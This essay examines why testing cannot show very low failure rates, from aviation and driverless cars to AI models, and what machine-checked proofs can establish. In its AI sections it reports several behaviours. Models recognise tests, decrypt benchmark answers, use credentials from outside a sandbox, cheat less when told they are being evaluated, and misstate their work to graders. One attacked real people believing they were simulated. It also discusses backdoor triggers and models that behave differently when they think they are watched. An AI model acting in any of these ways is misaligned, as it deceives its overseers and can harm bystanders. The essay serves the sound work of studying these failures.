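After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, which would also depend on how likely the tester considered various failure rates before the test.

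Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure. A single failure in $n$ independent trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

### The aviation target

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the most often quoted target for civil airliners, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a critical system would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule above, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

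In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. They considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is one tenth of the hourly failure rate in the airliner target. A single copy would run for 1,141,550 years on average before it failed. With ten copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

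When a test exposes a fault, programmers fix it and carry on testing. A "reliability growth model" uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. A flight control system that takes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

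Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

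Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.32 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls do not work that way. Language models are closer to the exception, since a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. Testing them is therefore limited by the number of trials and the work of judging them, and much less by elapsed time.

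### Starting from a prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Say the rate is $\lambda$ failures per hour, and describe the prior belief by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of running for a further $t$ hours without one is

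$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}.$$

If a tester starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To reach an even chance of lasting another $10^9$ hours, the tester has to watch it run for $10^9$ hours without a failure.

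The simplified formula corresponds to $a=1$ and $b=0$, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. Under that prior, the probability that the failure rate $\lambda$ is below $3/t_0$ is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95 per cent. A Bayesian therefore gets the same bound as the rule of three, and can interpret the 95 per cent as the probability that $\lambda$ is below it.

An observer who starts out more confident would need less testing, but that initial confidence has to come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which someone wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe in the million failure-free hours before the test starts.

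A developer's track record can give some confidence in its next product. If a method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects, an observer who started out ignorant of its success rate would put the chance of success on the next one at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 18 successes that is 95 per cent, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of failure, far above $10^{-9}$. AI developers also argue from their track records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that experience with the company's earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that the developer did not intend) is unlikely to exist undetected in the newer ones. The formula assumes that the old products and the new one are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI models because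 developers release a new model to do things the last one could not.

### Driverless cars

Testing works much better when failures are common enough to count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation compared driverless cars with American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. This figure again follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

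Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent is harder. The relative uncertainty in a count of $k$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so this precision requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are around 70 times as common as deaths, so 125 million miles would be enough to measure the injury rate as precisely.

By January 2025, cars run by the company Waymo had driven more than 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes on those miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury, with a confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent, which is wide but well above zero. Even a record of no deaths would have shown very little about the risk of fatal crashes, because human drivers, at the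 national average, would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance.

These results are also stronger evidence because Waymo's cars were tested in actual use, carrying passengers on real streets, and because a crash that seriously injures someone is hard to miss.

### A billion conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and causes a certain harm in one of every 10 million. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million clean test conversations to exclude a rate that high. If the developer tests only a million and finds nothing, the harm could still happen 100 times a day after release. Showing that the expected number is below one a year would take about a trillion clean tests.

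In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to learn more from each test. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, but a researcher can use the probabilities a language model computes to estimate how likely it was to misbehave on a given query, even if the chance is one in a million. This probability is negligible for most queries and much higher for a few. The highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers fitted a curve to the highest values they had and extended it to larger samples, much as engineers estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

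In this model, the logarithm of the highest failure probability among the queries shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2 per cent, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

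Jones and colleagues tried this on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that gain power, and forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used. About 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the risk they later measured. A developer could use such a forecast when deciding whether to release a model, although an error of a factor of ten could mean 1,000 harmful conversations a day instead of 100. The method also depends on bad behaviour varying gradually across queries, so that mildly bad ones can help predict worse ones. If a model misbehaves only after one particular phrase and is otherwise safe, the method has no trend to extrapolate.

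### What the bound takes for granted

The rule of three applies only if the test inputs match the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A chatbot's environment also changes in response to the chatbot, as people discover new uses for it, hold longer conversations than the testers did, and connect it to their email. The trials must also be independent, and they are not when testers generate millions of conversations from a few thousand templates. A model that handles a template well once will probably handle it well again, so the effective number of trials may be closer to the number of templates.

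The bound also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a judge catches only a fraction $s$ of them, a clean result shows only that the rate is below $3/(sn)$. No one knows $s$ for kinds of failure that have not yet been seen, so the size of this correction is unknown. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searching the company's records for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

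No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so developers have to use AI models as judges. Adding a second judge may not help much. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Combining the versions helped, but far less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, two AI judges may well overlook the same subtle harm because it is hard for both of them to detect.

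The third assumption is that the system stays the same. Developers retrain their models and change the instructions and tools around them, often to fix something that a test revealed. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and they saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials goes back to zero with every new version. Test results may also not carry over between two products built on the same network. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models in the title are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Even a million refusals of dangerous requests by Fable would therefore be little evidence about how Mythos would respond.

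Finally, the bound assumes that nobody is choosing inputs in order to cause a failure, as people who attack chatbots do.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing AI also poses a difficulty that aircraft engineers did not face. A capable model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers.

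By the end of 2026, it had become normal in some kinds of test for models to recognise that they were being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as people intend when it has an opportunity not to. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

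In November 2026, the news site Help Net Security reported Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2. Researchers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and placed models in it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

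The drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent could mean that training improved the model, or that the model got better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over which of these explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a related investigation.

Recognising a test is distinct from changing behaviour because of it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test, and the results would be just as informative.

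In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether models cheat less when told they are being evaluated. The task was a "honeypot", which offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. However, the large drop for Fable 5.2 is what one would expect if it behaves better when it knows about the test.

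While reading transcripts, peralice also nearly dismissed some correct reports of cheating as errors by the automatic grader, because the model described its work so convincingly. The model had misstated the numbers in its code. So a model that describes its work dishonestly can make the judge unreliable as well as the sample.

The rule of three can give a much weaker limit on a model's failure rate when the model recognises tests. If a model recognises 96 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, only the remaining 4 per cent are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. Out of 30 million clean trials, that leaves 1.2 million, so the limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is 1 in 400,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. At a billion conversations a day, that allows up to 2,500 harmful ones daily. This is a pessimistic reading of AISI's figure, since a model that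 considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily conclude that it is.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

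Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing a model's bad behaviour in a test because the model thought nothing was real. Four incidents that Anthropic found support this advice. In these incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the open internet. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a test will therefore sometimes do real damage.

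### Two theorems about black-box tests

In a black-box test, the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Two mathematical results from 2026 describe how such tests can fail.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves differently in some hidden context, or "trigger". The trigger is present in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger fraction $\delta$ of real ones. One of the examples is a driverless car that developers test on a dataset with very little snow and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. After $m$ random tests, any method of estimating the harm in real use has a worst-case average error of at least

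$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one act identically except when the trigger is present. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the tests contains the trigger and the two models produce the same results. The tester must then give both the same estimate of harm. Since their true levels of harm differ by at least $\delta L$, the estimate is wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them.

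Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs and in 20 per cent of real ones, and the model always does harm when it appears. The error is then at least 4.5 percentage points. If all 10,000 tests were clean, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. That bound is mathematically correct for the test inputs, but the trigger is far more common in real ones.

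Testers can also choose each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this need not help if the trigger is scattered so evenly over the inputs that every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting it. The worst-case error is then at least $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$. This result is much weaker because it depends on $\varepsilon$ rather than $\delta$, since a trigger scattered this way is, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests. With the numbers above, the error would be only about two in a million. For a trigger that is common in use yet impossible to find by testing, Srivastava has to use cryptography, so that anyone with a secret key can produce the trigger at will but a tester without the key cannot.

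Srivastava states that these are worst cases and do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. The theorems rule out a general guarantee from black-box tests, but they do not show how often these cases occur.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is about models that respond to signs of a test. Its main theorem assumes that the tester observes a finite set of interactions, that the model's behaviour may depend on some cue that accompanies testing, and that there are two possible models that act identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can establish which of the two models the tester has. This conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, so the main question is whether such pairs exist in practice.

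Santos-Grueiro simulates agents crossing a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
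|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

In a second example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. With the exact wording from training, it gave the correct label every time on new prompts. With 2,880 reworded versions, half for each setting, it gave the correct label only 15.9 per cent of the time. It usually gave no valid label at all, and it produced "comply" just once. A tester who did not know the original wording could therefore have tried thousands of variations and almost never seen the "comply" label. The model only printed labels and was deliberately trained to switch between them, so the result shows that such models are possible but not that they are common.

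A more encouraging result from the same work is that a model can act differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them from real use. If $I$ is the information, in nats, that the model's surroundings give about which setting it is in, and the two settings are equally likely, then the probability of any action can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. A model that guesses correctly 55 per cent of the time has $I \approx 0.005$, which limits the difference to 10 percentage points. More realistic tests help because they reduce $I$ and so lower this limit. But a limit of 10 percentage points is far too high to rule out harms that occur once in 10 million conversations. Lowering it to one in 10 million would require $I$ to be about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, and no practical test could come close to that.

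### Looking inside the model

Both theorems apply to a tester who has access only to inputs and outputs. Developers also have the weights and can record a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether a hidden trigger is active.

Srivastava gives a bound for this case too. Let $\gamma$ be the probe's accuracy on inputs with the trigger plus its accuracy on inputs without it, minus one, so that a perfect probe has $\gamma = 1$ and a useless one has $\gamma = 0$. To estimate the harm in real use to within $r$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, a tester needs about

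$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from real use and as many from tests. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, that is about 1.5 million of each to get within one percentage point with 95 per cent probability. The trigger's rarity in tests has dropped out of the formula, which would be a great improvement.

The proof, however, does not hold for rare triggers. Its formula for correcting the harm estimates for the probe's mistakes works when half of all inputs contain the trigger but fails when few do. With the same probe, a trigger in 1 per cent of inputs, and a model that does harm whenever the trigger appears and never otherwise, the formula puts the harm rate on triggered inputs at about 9 per cent, when it is really 100 per cent. A better formula could fix this, but the number of test samples would then have to grow as the trigger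 got rarer in the tests, because nobody can measure the harm a trigger causes without seeing it happen. Without such examples, a probe can still raise an alarm when the model's internal state looks unusual.

In 2024 a team at Anthropic built probes for models that colleagues had trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. The probes almost perfectly separated the prompts that set off the bad behaviour from those that didn't, and the team did not need examples of the behaviour to build the probes. But a trigger that was deliberately trained into a model may leave a much clearer mark on its activations than one that arises by accident.

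Anthropic has also used internal measurements to study evaluation awareness. As cheema describes, an AI investigator reviews transcripts of the model's behaviour using tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These readings can detect awareness that the model never states. However, cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

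Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that awareness and repeating the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers located internal patterns associated with recognising a test and weakened them while the model ran. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though generally no more common than in earlier models. The comparison gives a rough estimate of the effect's size, which a black-box test could not have provided. The evidence is still indirect, because weakening those patterns may disturb other processes in the network and the altered model is not the one people use.

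## What a machine-checked proof can establish

A proof avoids the problems of sampling, but for a long time writing one took too much work for almost everyone. Work on seL4 took 20 person-years, which Kleppmann calculates as half a person-day per line of code, and each line needed 23 lines of proof. Kleppmann also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, tolerating bugs was cheaper than writing proofs to rule them out.

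*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes engineers' new enthusiasm for proofs mainly to AI that writes code. People understand less of the programs that AI agents write for them, so they need another reason to believe the programs work, and the same agents can write the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published a project that shows how much this approach can achieve.

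### From a random test to a theorem

The project began with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this for open-source libraries. To connect a library to a fuzzer, someone writes an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example to the function that opens an image file. An entry point is already most of a specification, because it determines which inputs count (any bytes) and what a failure is (a crash).

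EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic restated the expected results of these tests as properties of compiled programs. In outline, the theorem for one entry point is

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB:}\quad \text{run}(B, x) = \text{normal exit}.$$

Here $B$ is the compiled program, and "run" is a mathematical description of what a computer does with it. A normal exit means that the program finishes without crashing, accessing memory it isn't allowed to use, or failing any of the checks its programmers wrote into it. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer will try only a tiny fraction of them.

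$B$ consists of instructions for RISC-V, a publicly documented processor design. Anthropic could have proved theorems about the source code that programmers write, but the result would then also have depended on the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this reason for working with compiled code, and adds that one model of the processor then works for programs written in any language.

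### How a proof covers every input

A made-up example shows the main technique. A program reads a number $n$ from the first byte of a file, checks that $n$ is at most 100, and then copies the next $n$ bytes one at a time into a space of 100 bytes that starts at memory address $b$. (Assume that the file is always long enough.) A test would run the copying loop for one particular file. A proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. If $i$ is the number of bytes copied so far, a suitable invariant is

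$$0 \le i \le n \le 100.$$

The invariant is true at the beginning because $i$ is zero and $n$ has passed the check. Suppose it is true at the start of some pass and the program still has bytes to copy. Then $i$ is less than $n$, so the next byte goes to address $b+i$, which is at most $b+99$, still inside the space. The pass then increases $i$ by one, which leaves it no larger than $n$, so the invariant holds for the next pass too. Therefore no pass writes outside the space, whatever the file contains. The loop must also end, because $i$ grows on every pass and cannot exceed $n$.

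If the programmer forgot the check, the proof fails at the step that needs $n \le 100$, because nothing in the program guarantees it. That step also suggests an input that would break the program. If a file's first byte is 101, the program writes past the end of the space. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of fault that attackers have used for decades to take over computers.

While writing its proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These errors are probably the best evidence that the proofs covered something the tests did not, since fuzzers had already tested the same libraries through the same entry points.

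A proof about compiled code follows the same pattern as the copying example, but it must track what every instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for an 18,000-instruction program, or 33 lines per instruction, and about 180 million lines for the whole project. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project's total at a billion. Nobody will read a proof of either length, but the kernel of Rocq, the proof system that Anthropic used, checked the steps. Anthropic described the whole job as a few weeks' work.

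Those weeks are not directly comparable to seL4's 20 person-years, because most of Anthropic's theorems are about crashes, whereas the seL4 team proved that their code does only what a description of the whole system's behaviour allows. An image library could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes. Claude did prove some stronger results. OpenNET mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its file format.

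Claude also wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language, together with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof could not show whether that description matched Python as people use it, so the researchers generated more than 1.7 million random Python programs and ran them on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

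### What the no-crash theorems leave open

The theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. A function that none of these entry points calls may still crash. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem does not apply to the old version, which some people may still be running. Claude could not prove some programs safe, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic published the specifications for these so that others could try.

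Anthropic's work on logic bugs also shows that a library proven not to crash can still have many of these bugs, because they seldom cause crashes. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best, but none of them proves that no such bugs remain.

The model of the computer is also simpler than most real computers. It runs one thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and has a fixed amount of memory. Each program contains all the library code it needs, whereas an ordinary Linux program loads much of it from shared files when it starts. OpenNET lists faults involving several threads, shared files or misbehaving hardware as outside the proofs.

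Leip, quoting Anthropic and Theorem, also points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips with glibc, the usual standard library on Linux, while the proofs are about RISC-V programs built with a smaller library called musl. For example, musl's RISC-V code for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions with four jumps, while the version that glibc selects for one modern x86 processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. A proof about the 14 instructions gives no information about mistakes in the 316. The proofs are still good evidence about faults in the source code of a library such as libexpat, because its RISC-V, x86 and ARM versions are built from the same source code.

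Leip's colleagues at the security firm Zellic have started to close this gap. About six weeks after they began, they published a proof that covers a run of an x86 program built with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof needs many assumptions for such a small result. The processor must be the same model as in their development machine, Linux must not refuse a request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The proof also allows the program to get stuck while glibc is starting up, as long as it does nothing forbidden on the way.

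### Proving that messages stay secret

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, was meant to prove a more ambitious property than the absence of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. Cryptographers had long studied the design of Signal's protocol, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages. But a proof that the design is sound would not reveal mistakes in the code that implements it.

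Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The theorems are about a test program that sets up one-to-one conversations and sends messages in them. They do not cover the whole of Signal's code library, let alone the app.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and the agents then took four weeks to prove it. People had to review only about 1 per cent of the code. If that is 1 per cent of several million lines, they still had to review tens of thousands of lines, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorems mean less than they appear to.

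DeepMind therefore put two bugs that Signal's programmers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. Both times the system produced a checked proof that the altered copy was insecure. This mainly tested the specification, because the faulty copies might have satisfied a definition of security that was too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds, but the idea is good because it tests the specification, which is where a proof is weakest.

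### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker and the hardware. Keles notes that seL4 and CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, both had bugs even though experts had examined them closely for years.

Testing has found bugs in verified software, in parts that the proof did not cover. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that testing C compilers with randomly generated programs had uncovered more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. This included CompCert, but its wrong-code bugs were all in parts that the proof did not cover. The researchers used about six years of processor time looking for a wrong-code bug in the parts it did cover and found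 none. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean turned up a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

In both cases the proof held, and the faults were in what people had trusted without proof. Keles would like people to name the properties they have verified instead of talking about "formally verified software". When proofs took experts years, it was fairly safe to assume that nobody would write one for a trivial property. That assumption is no longer safe now that an AI can write a proof in an afternoon.

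### The statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$, which has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Buzzard writes it in Lean as

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

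This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include zero. The two sides are equal when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero and $n$ is 3.

A mistake of this type is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and someone will eventually ask why. A statement that is too weak is much worse. If the condition had accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet it, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would then accept a very short proof of it under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem.

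The Lean code accompanying a paper sometimes proves a theorem other than the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Lean code accompanied 290 of the results, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper the main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from section 5, not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. OpenAI has also retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

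Checking a statement takes longer when the definitions behind it are long. Buzzard's example is the company Axiom's recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem. If somebody had defined one of the groups wrongly, the catalogue would probably have been missing an entry and the theorem would have been false. This is a good argument, but it would not reveal an extra entry if the theorem asserts only that every finite simple group is in the catalogue.

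Checking that a proof establishes the intended claim is easier when people have already agreed on how to state that claim. In 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which Claude wrote in 11 days. A separate program confirmed that the theorem proved was the same as the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, whose definitions human experts have checked. Software seldom has such a reference statement. "Does not crash" comes close, since programmers largely agree on what it means.

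AI can also make mistakes when it writes both the model of a program and the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct, because a theorem about a description of the code applies to the code only if the description is accurate.

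### The machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. Proofs are about abstract objects, such as an algorithm or an imaginary machine that follows its rules perfectly. When a real computer runs a program, electric currents cause other electric currents. People can find out only by observation whether this happens as the rules describe, and observation never gives certainty.

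The article caused an uproar among computer scientists. Defenders of verification replied that they had never promised certainty about hardware. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the same gap between a mathematical model and the thing it describes exists wherever people apply mathematics. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse proves something about a model of the solar system, and the prediction is valuable even though nobody can prove that the model matches the real solar system.

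Fetzer was right about the logic, and the Spectre attack of 2018 shows that his point has practical consequences. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by measuring how long certain operations take. A program may provably never read a certain piece of memory under the processor's official rules, while the chip briefly reads it anyway. The proof is still correct, because those rules don't cover guessed instructions.

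Barwise's comparison is still the better guide to how much a proof is worth. Concluding that a real machine behaves like its model requires evidence from observation, but this is a much smaller and more manageable step than generalizing from a few thousand test runs to every possible input. Engineers can compare a model of RISC-V with actual chips, instruction by instruction, and every proof that uses the model benefits. Leip points out that people have to examine the model and the checker only once, however many programs they go on to verify.

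Readers also have to examine the tools that connect a proof to the system it describes. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers must trust to accept a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system built around RISC-V. The list includes the RISC-V community's official description of the processor, written in a language called Sail, and the software that translated this description into Lean. If the translation contained a mistake, the proofs would still be valid, but they would be about a different processor from the one officially described.

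### The checker

In July 2026 someone got an invalid proof past the checker, although Kleppmann had written in December 2025 that the checker's small size made this "virtually impossible".

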